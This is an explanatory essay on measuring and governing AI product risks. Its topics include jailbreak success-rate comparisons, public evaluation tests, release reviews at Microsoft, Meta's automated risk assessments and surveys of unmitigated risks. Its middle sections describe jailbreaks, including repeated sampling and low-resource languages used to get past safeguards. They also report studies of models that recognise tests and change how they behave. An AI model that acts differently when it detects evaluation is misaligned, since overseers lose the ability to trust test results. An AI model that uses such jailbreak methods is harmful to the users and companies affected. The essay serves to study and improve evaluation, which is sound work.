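Comparisons can go wrong too. Red teams used to report mainly what they found, but many now also report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieved. Companies and researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a mitigation worked.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence doesn't support many such claims. They say a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

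A well-known study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But the new method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the older method got a single response.

An attacker can get a high success rate from a poor method by trying it many times. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

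Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on older models from Meta's Llama 2 family, using 100 harmful requests. The original study had varied the model's sampling settings, which control how random its answers are. With one attempt per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. With 49 attempts, it rose as the answers became more random. Most of the method's apparent success therefore came from repeated attempts. In another experiment, they sent 160 harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with settings that made the answers very random. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

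Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different risks. An employee who wants a colleague's insurance record can keep trying, so the benefits team should measure how often an attacker succeeds within, say, 100 attempts. A manager who innocently asks about Dana Ruiz will probably ask once, so the rate for a single attempt is more relevant. The team should report the number of attempts with every rate and never compare a one-attempt rate with a 100-attempt rate.

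The prompts can also be poor examples of harm. One study's "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous even though it was mostly being helpful.

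The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which attacks succeed against both systems 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For system A, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones. For system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B, so a buyer would wrongly conclude that A is safer. Researchers have found such uneven errors in practice, with some judges often misclassifying one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely making that mistake with other models.

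Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what is being measured, making sure the quantities are comparable, checking that the prompts would really be harmful to answer, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. They exempt red teaming that only aims to find new problems, since one real example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Several of them work at Microsoft, which acknowledged in its 2026 report that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and AI judges.

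### Tests that practitioners can't use

A team with little time might prefer downloading a public test to building one. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works. It draws on interviews with 12 people whose jobs included evaluating products built on language models, most of them at large technology companies or AI startups. The interviews covered representational harms, such as stereotypes and demeaning language.

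All of them had rejected at least one public test because they doubted it was useful, and several had been unable to use any. The main problems were that the tests often lacked validity and that they didn't fit the product. One person opened a dataset that was supposed to measure gender bias and found that many of the samples only contained gender-related words. Someone testing a workplace tool, for example, had little use for scenarios from casual chat.

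Half of the interviewees were uncomfortable using public tests because a model might have seen the questions during training and scored well by remembering the answers. Others struggled to interpret the results. One described ending up with a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Similarly, the team in the benefits example can use statistics to check whether the defect rate is below 2%, but someone still has to decide whether 2% is acceptable.

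The most worrying finding is that five interviewees said they often gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't identify a clear way to mitigate it. One explained that "you only have so many hours in a week". This is understandable under a deadline, but it means that the harms that are hardest to mitigate may never be measured. A manager reading a page of low defect rates might not notice that these harms are missing. Research into a remedy is also harder to justify when nobody knows how common the harm is. Following NIST's advice to record every unmeasured risk would at least show which harms had been left out.

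Harvey and colleagues' twelve interviews are good evidence that these problems exist in real companies, but a survey would be needed to estimate how common they are. The researchers stopped when several interviews in a row had produced no new kind of problem. They sent unsolicited emails to 73 people, which led to one interview, and they think people who had run into problems were more likely to take part.

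### Models that recognise a test

A test can have a clear definition, realistic topics and an accurate judge and still produce a wrong result if the model behaves differently during tests. If the model behaves more safely when tested than in normal use, the test will understate the risk.

Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about the origin of 413 records of tests and 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. For a random pair of one test record and one real record, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The two weakest models scored 76%, and guessing would give 50%. In each family of closed models, the newest did best, so later models are probably better still.

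The evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test is more mixed than the evidence that they recognise it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test. They may try to look good, or comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. A test could therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is.

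Some of the strongest evidence comes from experiments that directly change a model's internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with being tested and found that this changed how often models complied with harmful requests. This shows that the signals affect compliance, although altering them directly may produce larger changes than an ordinary test prompt would.

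*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them the researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones from the model's internal activity. A team that only searches for phrases like "this looks like a test" will miss such cases.

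*A Calibrated Instrument* notes that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. I think that was the right decision, since a good result would have been impossible to interpret.

The danger is probably smaller for the benefits assistant than for a frontier model being tested for deception, but the team can reduce it with little effort. It can base its test prompts on real emails to the benefits office, with the spelling mistakes left in, and use ordinary names instead of "Test Employee 7". After release, it can run the same judge on a sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protections. If the defect rate is much higher than in testing, the team has reason to distrust the original number, because either the model behaves differently with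 real users or the test prompts were unrealistic.

### Why imperfect numbers are still useful

Measuring is still worthwhile despite the many possible errors, because the team has to make decisions about the product anyway and would otherwise rely on the impressions of the people who built it. The 1,000 conversations leave a lot of uncertainty about the assistant's true defect rate, but they rule out that it invents remarks in a quarter of such conversations. An engineer who tried ten prompts and saw no problem couldn't rule that out with much confidence. Even if the rate were a quarter, there would be about a 6% chance of ten clean replies.

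Measurements are more reliable for comparing two versions of a product than for estimating how much harm it causes. Microsoft (2026) recommends running ASSERT to find defects, adding controls, and rerunning it. If the prompts and judge stay the same, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both versions, many of the errors cancel out in the comparison.

Suppose the benefits team adds an instruction never to discuss an employee's performance, and the judge's flags fall from 3.0% to 2.2%. After correcting for the judge's errors, the defect rate has fallen proportionally much more, from about 1.1% to 0.2%, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms. A difference this small could easily be due to chance with 1,000 conversations per version, but that would be very unlikely with 10,000. The team should also count how often the new version refuses legitimate questions, since an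 assistant that refused everything would have no defects of this kind.

The team could fix some of the errors quickly. Two people could read all 30 flagged replies in about an hour and remove the false alarms, then read a random sample of the other 970 to look for defects the judge missed. Human readers make mistakes too, but the team would no longer depend on the AI judge for the replies that matter most.

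Reading the failures also shows the team what to fix. Microsoft says the most useful output of ASSERT is often the collection of failures and the steps that led to them, rather than the overall score. If eight of the ten real defects came from conversations in which a manager demanded a yes-or-no answer, the engineers would know where to start, whether the true defect rate was 0.5% or 2%.

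## How does a company decide that a product may be released?

The benefits team now has an estimated defect rate and a set of failed conversations. It can fix the failures it finds and test again, but the assistant will never be perfect, so someone eventually has to accept the failures that remain. Microsoft's published cases show how a large company uses test results to make that decision.

### Four layers of mitigation

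Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* sorts mitigations into four layers. The last column shows how the benefits team could use each layer to prevent invented remarks about Dana Ruiz.

| Layer | What the team can change | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The choice of model, and sometimes its training | Pick a model that more readily admits it doesn't know |
| Safety system | Filters that check requests and replies | Block replies that judge a named employee |
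| System message and grounding | Standing instructions, and the sources that answers must rely on | Tell the model to answer only from the handbook and the user's own record |
| User experience | What people see and have to do | Link every answer to a page of the handbook |

At the model layer, Microsoft uses a cycle it calls "break-fix" on its small Phi models. Its developers attack the model, write training examples about the weaknesses they find, retrain it and repeat. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average. A team that rents someone else's model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can try several models in its own product before choosing one.

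The model behind Copilot Voice, the spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot, could imitate a real person's voice. To prevent this, the team added a filter that blocks any speech that differs too much from the voices users can select. The filter works even if the software can't identify whose voice the model is copying.

Instructions can also be effective. Testers found that a Phi-4 model guessed sensitive traits from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, most often their personality or where they came from. An instruction not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. However, Microsoft released the model openly, so developers who leave out the instruction lose this protection.

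At the user experience layer, a product can require a person's approval. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report only when the radiologist asks, and the draft can't enter the patient's record until the radiologist signs off.

Copilot Cowork's approval step works similarly, except for actions the user has already allowed. A worker who tells Cowork to answer every meeting request may therefore not see each reply before it goes out. Approval also protects people only if they read what they are approving. As a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, Cowork works within the user's existing permissions, so it can't open a file that the user can't.

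Microsoft uses several layers of safeguards because any one of them can fail. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But Microsoft's testers have used languages with little training data to get past safeguards, and the same language might defeat every layer. If 2% of attacks used such a language and nothing stopped them, about 2.1% of all attacks would succeed, 21 times as many. The team therefore has to test the layers together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can make the product look much safer than it is.

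### Testing again after a fix

In 2023, chatbots built with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for people without programming skills, sometimes gave answers that their source material didn't support. Microsoft reported in 2024 that after the team adjusted the model's instructions, the pass rate for questions within a chatbot's subject rose from 88.6% to 95.7%. The failure rate fell by about 62%, to roughly one answer in 23.

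The answer rate rose by 6% within a week because the new instructions also reduced unnecessary refusals, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more questions. Readers can't work out the sampling error without the number of test questions, but the team did check both kinds of failure.

The 2024 report also includes results that are harder to interpret. NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists who rate news sources, tried to make Microsoft's image generator Designer illustrate false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 images Designer produced, about 33 (12%) contained problematic content. Microsoft improved Designer's filters, prompt blocking and instructions, then reran the prompts that had caused problems, and 3.6% of the resulting images were problematic.

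It isn't clear what the 3.6% is a share of. It could be ten of the original 275 images, which would mean that about 30% of the known failures remained. It could also be one image out of 28, if some of the failed prompts had each produced several bad images, and in that case Microsoft had fixed nearly all of the failures.

Whichever is right, Microsoft reran only the prompts that had failed. Blocking a phrase can stop one prompt while a reworded version still works. Chance can also make a fix look better than it is, because an image generator gives different results each time. A prompt that produces a bad image half the time has a 50% chance of passing a second test even if nothing has changed. Microsoft also couldn't tell from this test whether its changes had caused new failures elsewhere.

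Microsoft could have set aside half of NewsGuard's prompts and used only the other half to improve Designer. It could then have tested the old and new versions on the unused half and compared the results.

Failed prompts are worth keeping because a later update can bring back an old problem. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool that turns red-team findings and past incidents into tests that developers can run automatically as they change an agent. For the benefits assistant, the team would turn the question about Dana Ruiz into one of these tests and run it before every update.

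### Five rounds of tests for MAI-Image-1

The testing of the image generator MAI-Image-1, outlined earlier, had five steps. Microsoft gives the finding and the response for each one in its 2026 report:

| Step | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the raw model | Some harmful images, especially after jailbreaks | Turn on the filters |
| 2. Test with filters on prompts and images | Strong results, with some unusual cases left | Look for the remaining gaps |
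| 3. Attack the filtered model with Microsoft's own prompts | A small number of mostly mild or ambiguous images | Add more detectors |
| 4. Run a public benchmark | More images blocked; the rest highly ambiguous | Move on to child safety |
| 5. Review child safety | Children could appear when the prompt only implied them | Make the filter more sensitive |

Testing the raw model first shows the team what its filters have to catch and what users could see if the filters failed. But Microsoft describes the results in words, without rates, so readers can follow the team's reasoning but can't tell how much each step helped.

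The fifth step involved deciding how strict the filter should be, a choice that every team with a filter has to make. A filter typically gives each image a score for how likely it is to break the rules, then blocks everything above a cut-off. A lower cut-off stops more harmful images but also more harmless ones.

Suppose people request a million images a day, of which 100 would be harmful. With a high cut-off, the filter might stop 90 of these and block 1,000 harmless images. With a lower cut-off, it might stop 98 and block 10,000 harmless images. The lower cut-off would therefore block 9,000 more harmless images to stop eight more harmful ones, or 1,125 for each additional harmful image stopped.

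Accepting more false alarms is an easy choice if the harmful images are sexual images of children, and Microsoft did so to protect children. It would be a bad choice if the images were only mildly rude, so a team should set a separate cut-off for each harm.

The next version, MAI-Image-2, used the same basic filters. The team reviewed more than 2,000 of its images by hand and found very few that might be harmful. One showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, so the team rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards. This is reassuring, but finding no serious failures in 2,000 images doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.15%, or 1,500 per million.

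### Expert review

After a product team finishes its tests, experts outside the team read the results. Under the process Microsoft described in 2024, senior experts could recommend or require further changes before launch. If they found a gap, they worked with the product team and its leaders to agree on more mitigations.

A review can also stop a team from applying a standard safeguard that doesn't suit its product. Copilot for Security helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, so they may need to see malicious code and offensive messages that an ordinary filter would hide. After a Sensitive Use review, the team designed the product to show this material when an analyst asks for it.

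Microsoft's reviewers have a growing workload. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Sensitive Use cases rose from 300 in 2023 to more than 450 in the later period. More than 30% of the recent Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar products, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

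Microsoft has tried to keep up by giving teams shared tests and instructions, and by training employees across the company to prepare them for review. In 2024 it also introduced a workflow tool and a dashboard that tracks which requirements teams have completed. This helps managers find missing work, but they can't tell from a completed requirement whether the product is safe enough.

Reviewers often have to rely on tests that the product team ran itself. Microsoft's central AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, or roughly one for every 25 generative AI reviews in 2025–26. The red team focuses on the riskiest products, which may be sensible, but reviewers of an ordinary product may have no independent test results to compare with the product team's.

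Outside organisations also test some products. In the year covered by the 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It has testing agreements with the AI institutes of the US and UK governments. Their evaluators give Microsoft feedback on its models and systems, but Microsoft decides whether to release them.

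### How safe is safe enough?

Microsoft says its teams reduce risks to "an acceptable level", but the release sections of its three annual reports give no numerical threshold for any product. The published cases give some indication of how teams decide.

The Phi developers worked with experts to decide when the models were safe enough, and compared the models with similar ones already on the market. This comparison is practical because it uses standards that other companies have shown they can meet. But those standards depend on competitors, so if every similar model gives dangerous medical advice, a new one can do the same and still look acceptable.

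The team behind Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, uses a stricter method. It runs automated tests for safety and for answers that the sources don't support, and halts deployment if the results fall below its quality bars. Microsoft doesn't publish the bars, but setting them in advance makes it harder for a team to excuse a bad result later.

The release sections also don't include the number of products that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes. The case studies show that reviews lead to changes, but they describe products that Microsoft later released.

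Even the count of nearly 2,500 reviews is ambiguous, because Microsoft's 2026 report variously describes them as cases that teams submitted, reviews that Microsoft conducted and releases that it assessed. If reviewers had stopped many products, there would be fewer releases than submissions.

Reviewers might refuse few products even when the review process is strong, because teams may abandon their worst ideas early or fix problems knowing that a review is coming. To tell a strong process from a weak one, readers would need to know how often reviewers demanded changes and what those changes were.

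Suppose the benefits assistant's reviewers receive the results from the first 1,000 test conversations. The estimated defect rate is 1.1%, below the team's threshold of 2%, but the range runs from 0.1% to 2.6% even before allowing for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

The reviewers could ask for 3,000 more test conversations, which would narrow the range but not reduce the harm. They could also approve the assistant for most employees but not for managers, who have the most reason to ask about someone's performance. Excluding managers would probably reduce the harm.

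If the reviewers approve the assistant for everyone, they should write down the risk they are accepting. "Residual risk: low" is too vague for anyone to dispute. A better statement is "When someone mentions a colleague, as many as 26 in 1,000 replies may contain an invented remark about that person." A senior manager or staff representative who reads this can decide whether they agree that the risk is acceptable.

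### Releasing to a few people first

Reviewers can approve a limited release before a full one. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to members of its early-access programme, Frontier, in late March 2026. It made the product generally available in June, after the team had collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked in real use. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* describes a similar preview for Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites. Users can watch what it does and interrupt it.

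Microsoft reports that more than 100 US radiologists used Smart Impression for 40,000 reports in a private preview. The team interviewed radiologists in two rounds, visited three sites, and studied which drafts the radiologists accepted with few or no changes. It used this information to improve the model before the public preview. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits.

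A tired radiologist can approve a mistake, so acceptance doesn't prove that a draft was accurate. But more than a quarter of Smart Impression's drafts needed larger changes or weren't used, so the sign-off requirement was clearly necessary. If the drafts had gone straight into patients' records, many would have lacked changes that a radiologist wanted.

A small release is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose 500 employees try the benefits assistant for a month, and only 20 of their conversations mention a colleague. If the assistant invented a remark in 2% of such conversations, the team would still have a 67% chance of seeing none. The team should use the trial to discover unexpected problems and keep using its larger test to check for invented remarks.

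Users can also ask for changes that testing would not identify. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, can search the web. Originally, administrators could turn this off only by also turning off a group of other features. Many wanted to control web search on its own for data privacy reasons, so Microsoft added a setting for it in November 2024.

### Monitoring and incidents

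After release, Microsoft requires product teams to collect user feedback and to have a process for dealing with problems. Reports also come from automated monitoring, outside researchers and employees, who can remain anonymous. If a problem is serious enough, specialists coordinate the response, find the cause and decide what to tell people. Afterwards, they look for lessons that could change the product or company policy.

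When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it checks other services that use similar models, because one weakness in a widely used model can affect many products. By 2025 the company had written response plans for 13 kinds of incident, and its staff rehearse them.

In 2025 Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions about reported or discovered issues. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases, which Microsoft classifies by impact:

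| Impact | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No vulnerability found | 28.0% |
| Exposing information | 21.3% |
| Harm caused by the AI | 13.0% |
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else) | 7.8% |
| No safety harm found | 7.4% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 5.6% |
| Running an attacker's code | 5.0% |
| Staff couldn't reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| Other | 7.4% |

In about 40% of the cases, staff found no vulnerability, found no safety harm, or couldn't reproduce the problem. This isn't necessarily wasted work, because if nobody ever reported a false alarm, people would probably be keeping quiet about real problems too.

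The figures can't show whether Microsoft's products became safer. More reports could mean more faults, more users or more researchers looking for faults. Readers would need to know how much people used each product to calculate a rate, as well as how many confirmed problems Microsoft fixed and how long each fix took.

Microsoft's incident figures may also miss ordinary mistakes. The company says that every AI incident it handled in 2024 involved malicious use and that none resulted from a malfunction. But Li and colleagues studied public incidents and found that hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users.

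The difference may come from what counts as an incident and who reports it. A researcher who steals test data from a chatbot knows something has gone wrong and has a place to report it. Someone who misses an insurance deadline because of a wrong answer may never realise the chatbot was at fault. For the benefits assistant, the team should therefore check a sample of answers against the handbook every month, even if no one complains.

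### Google, OpenAI and the Hiroshima reports

Google uses the same four functions as Microsoft. Its February 2025 progress report on responsible AI describes how it governs, maps, measures and manages risk. The shared vocabulary makes the two programmes easier to compare, although each company chooses how much risk it accepts.

OpenAI has clearer public rules for stopping a release, but they cover fewer harms. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework applies to capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls "High", the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.

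The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a chatbot told one person to ignore a blood clot, the harm would fall far below this level. The framework would not stop that chatbot's release, though OpenAI has other policies and tests for such cases.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is a similar policy for its most capable models. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI organisations made in May 2024. As a result, the public can read more about what would stop the release of a model that helps build weapons than about what would stop a bad health chatbot. This is partly reasonable, because the worst outcomes of helping build weapons are much larger. But everyday failures are much more common and easier to measure, so companies should be able to publish thresholds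 for them.

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023, allows comparison across a wider range of organisations. Under its voluntary reporting framework, organisations answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. Microsoft contributed to version 2.0 of the framework and says this version simplifies reporting, covers more of the companies that help build and supply AI, and adds questions about AI agents.

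When companies answer the same questions, it is easier to notice that one describes a release review and another doesn't. Their reports are less useful for judging how strict a review is, because each company describes its own work. A company could truthfully answer that experts review every release whether it refuses one product in ten or has never refused one.

### Meta's automated reviews

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software now does much of the reviewing of product changes. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, written for the US broadcaster NPR, Allyn and Bond (2025) used internal documents to report that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

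Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

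Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts and aren't rewarded for prioritising privacy. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more positive about automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work and help the company move quickly, as long as people checked the results.

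Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. They also suggested that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the EU.

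*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a fuller version of Meta's reply. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". People write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. If the automated review flags a problem or the rules don't cover a case, the case goes to a person. Sherman also confirmed that teams would receive instant decisions based on a questionnaire.

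Meta's claim that people control the process and critics' claim that no one examines most projects individually can both be true if people write the rules and software applies them to 90% of projects. The two sides disagree about whether the system can identify a project that needs a person's attention. The system relies on answers from the product team, which may not understand the risk or may want to launch quickly.

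Audits can measure this problem, but they can't catch every mistake. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 changes a year and automates 9,000 of those reviews. If the software wrongly treats 1% of the automated cases as low-risk, it makes 90 mistakes. An audit of a random 5% of the automated cases would find only four or five of them. The company could use these to estimate the error rate and improve its rules, but about 85 risky changes would still reach users without a person looking at them. It would do better to audit more where mistakes would do the most harm, such as in changes that affect children.

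Meta has since laid off some of the people who did this work. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that the company eliminated roles in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that the cuts affected more than 100 people. The cuts are consistent with Meta's claim that routine reviews need fewer staff, but they also leave fewer people to check the software and handle difficult cases.

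By March 2026, Meta had made AI a central part of its risk reviews. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a system that finds the relevant legal requirements, prefills documents and checks for problems throughout development. Protti says this helps teams address concerns faster and more accurately. According to Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, human experts remain central and can spend more time on complex or high-impact cases.

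In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI isn't suited to assessing risks and that Meta is putting profit ahead of safety.

Their objection does not apply to some of this work. If a rule says that a product must delete certain data after 90 days, software can check every change and will probably be more reliable than a reviewer who has to remember the rule. Checking during development also gives engineers time to fix a problem before launch. But software that applies existing rules is much less likely to notice a new kind of harm, such as a teenager slowly coming to depend on a chatbot that never says anything forbidden. Filling in the documents automatically could make this worse, because a team may approve a plausible list of risks without thinking about what is missing.

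## How often are known risks left unmitigated?

Nobody has counted how often companies release products with dangers someone on staff knew about, but surveys, published documents and a few well-documented cases show where the process fails.

### Four ways to fail

The benefits assistant could fail its users in four ways:

| Failure | Benefits assistant | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
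| Nobody lists the risk | The team doesn't consider that managers will ask about employees' performance | The risk list |
| The team lists the risk but doesn't measure it | It writes "may invent remarks about employees" on its form and runs no test | The test plan and results |
| Someone measures or reports the risk, but the company doesn't fix it | Tests find invented remarks, and the company releases the assistant unchanged | The release decision, or the reply to a complaint |
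| The company adds a fix that doesn't work in use | A filter stops the remarks in English but not in Spanish | Results from real use |

A risk that the team never listed may still be well known to others. X's annual risk reports, for example, never mentioned Grok, but regulators and researchers easily saw why it belonged in them once the images appeared.

The four failures need different remedies. Better tests won't help if managers already have the results and release the product anyway, and a stricter release rule won't prevent a harm that nobody thought of.

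Leaving a risk in place can be a sensible decision. If the assistant's answers are slightly wordier in Spanish, the company might reasonably accept this and spend its time fixing wrong enrolment deadlines instead. Any count of unmitigated risks will therefore include some that companies had good reason to accept.

### What companies tell surveys

The best recent figures come from a survey of about 500 organisations that the consultancy McKinsey ran between December 2025 and January 2026. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They named the AI risks they considered relevant and those their organisations were actively mitigating. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's HAI institute, gives the results for each risk. The last column is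 calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Concerned organisations not mitigating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | At least 4% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | At least 15% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | At least 16% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | At least 19% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | At least 22% |
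| Unintended actions by AI | 44% | 29% | At least 34% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | At least 36% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | At least 27% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | At least 57% |

Out of every 100 organisations, 44 considered unintended actions a relevant risk and 29 were mitigating it. At least 15 of the 44, or about a third, were therefore not mitigating a risk they considered relevant. The share would be higher if some of the 29 didn't consider the risk relevant.

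The gaps for unintended actions and explainability are larger than those for intellectual property and privacy, which McKinsey describes as especially pronounced. Unintended actions are a particular worry with agents, which large companies are adopting quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This newer survey also covered which risks organisations were working to mitigate, but not which they considered relevant, so it can't be used to update the table.

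A smaller gap doesn't always mean more mitigation. In the previous year's survey, 60% of respondents considered privacy relevant and 46% were mitigating it. A year later the figures were 54% and 44%. The gap fell from 14 points to 10 even though slightly fewer organisations were mitigating the risk. An organisation can close its gap by dealing with a risk or by ceasing to worry about it. (The change may also be partly due to different organisations answering each year.)

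These figures are self-reported, and "actively mitigating" could mean a filter that engineers test every week or a paragraph in the staff handbook. People who run AI governance know more about it than most of their colleagues, but they also have a reason to make it sound good. Each answer covers a whole organisation, so a bank could truthfully say that it mitigates privacy risks while one of its chatbots has no privacy safeguards. The survey also left out China.

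A "no" answer is also ambiguous, because the organisation may have neglected the risk, only recently discovered it, judged it too small to matter or left it to a supplier. The survey can't distinguish risks that nobody measured from risks that someone measured but didn't mitigate, and it misses any risk the respondents hadn't thought of.

About 8% of the 500 organisations surveyed, or roughly 40, said they had experienced an AI incident. Among those that had, the share rating their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18% in a year, but the group is so small that four different answers would account for the whole fall.

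For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 large companies in February and March 2024. They asked about mitigations only for risks each executive had already marked as relevant, and counted only measures that were fully in operation. This design suits the question better because it avoids guesswork about which of the companies that recognised a risk had also mitigated it. However, an executive may still not know whether a particular filter works. The researchers concluded that companies needed to close a gap between planning and execution.

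### What developers publish

Documents that developers publish about their AI are a different kind of evidence because anyone can read them. The most common is the model card, a short description of what a model is for, how its developers tested it, and what its limitations and risks are.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 model cards from July 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% of the cards, about 64,000, mentioned risks. Of these, 96% had risk sections identical to text in a set of 2,672 cards. So fewer than 1% of all the cards had a risk section written for that model.

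Copying the original model's risk warnings can be reasonable when a developer makes only a small change, because most of the original risks still apply. But if a developer adapts a general text model to answer benefits questions, a copied warning that it "may produce biased text" does not cover the risk that users will miss insurance deadlines.

The 14% figure also counts a model that nobody uses the same as one that millions use. An earlier analysis of 32,000 model cards, which Rao and colleagues cite, found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards but in 39% of the 100 most downloaded. These sections are therefore more common for widely used models, where they matter more, though most of those 100 still had none.

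Model cards describe models, and a product team can assess its application thoroughly without editing the card of the model inside it. The *2025 AI Agent Index* is closer to finished products. Ozisik, Casper and Kolt, in *2025 AI Agent Index*, and their co-authors documented 30 leading agents using public information and emails with the developers. The AI Agent Index reports that:

- 4 of the 30 agents had a system card (a longer safety document) of their own;
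- 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests;
- 23 had no third-party testing on record;
- 9 reported results on tests of what the agent can do.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that developers share plenty about their bots' abilities but withhold evidence about safety. Stanford HAI found a similar pattern in models. Nearly all the leading developers reported scores on standard ability tests, but of seven prominent models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had scores on more than two of the responsible AI tests the institute looked for.

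A company that discloses no safety work may still have done some. Microsoft tested Copilot Health extensively but published no scores, so a count of published safety results would miss that work. Stanford HAI makes the same point about the leading AI companies, which run internal tests but don't report them in a comparable form. The index's researchers also note that some Chinese developers may follow safety standards without documenting it publicly.

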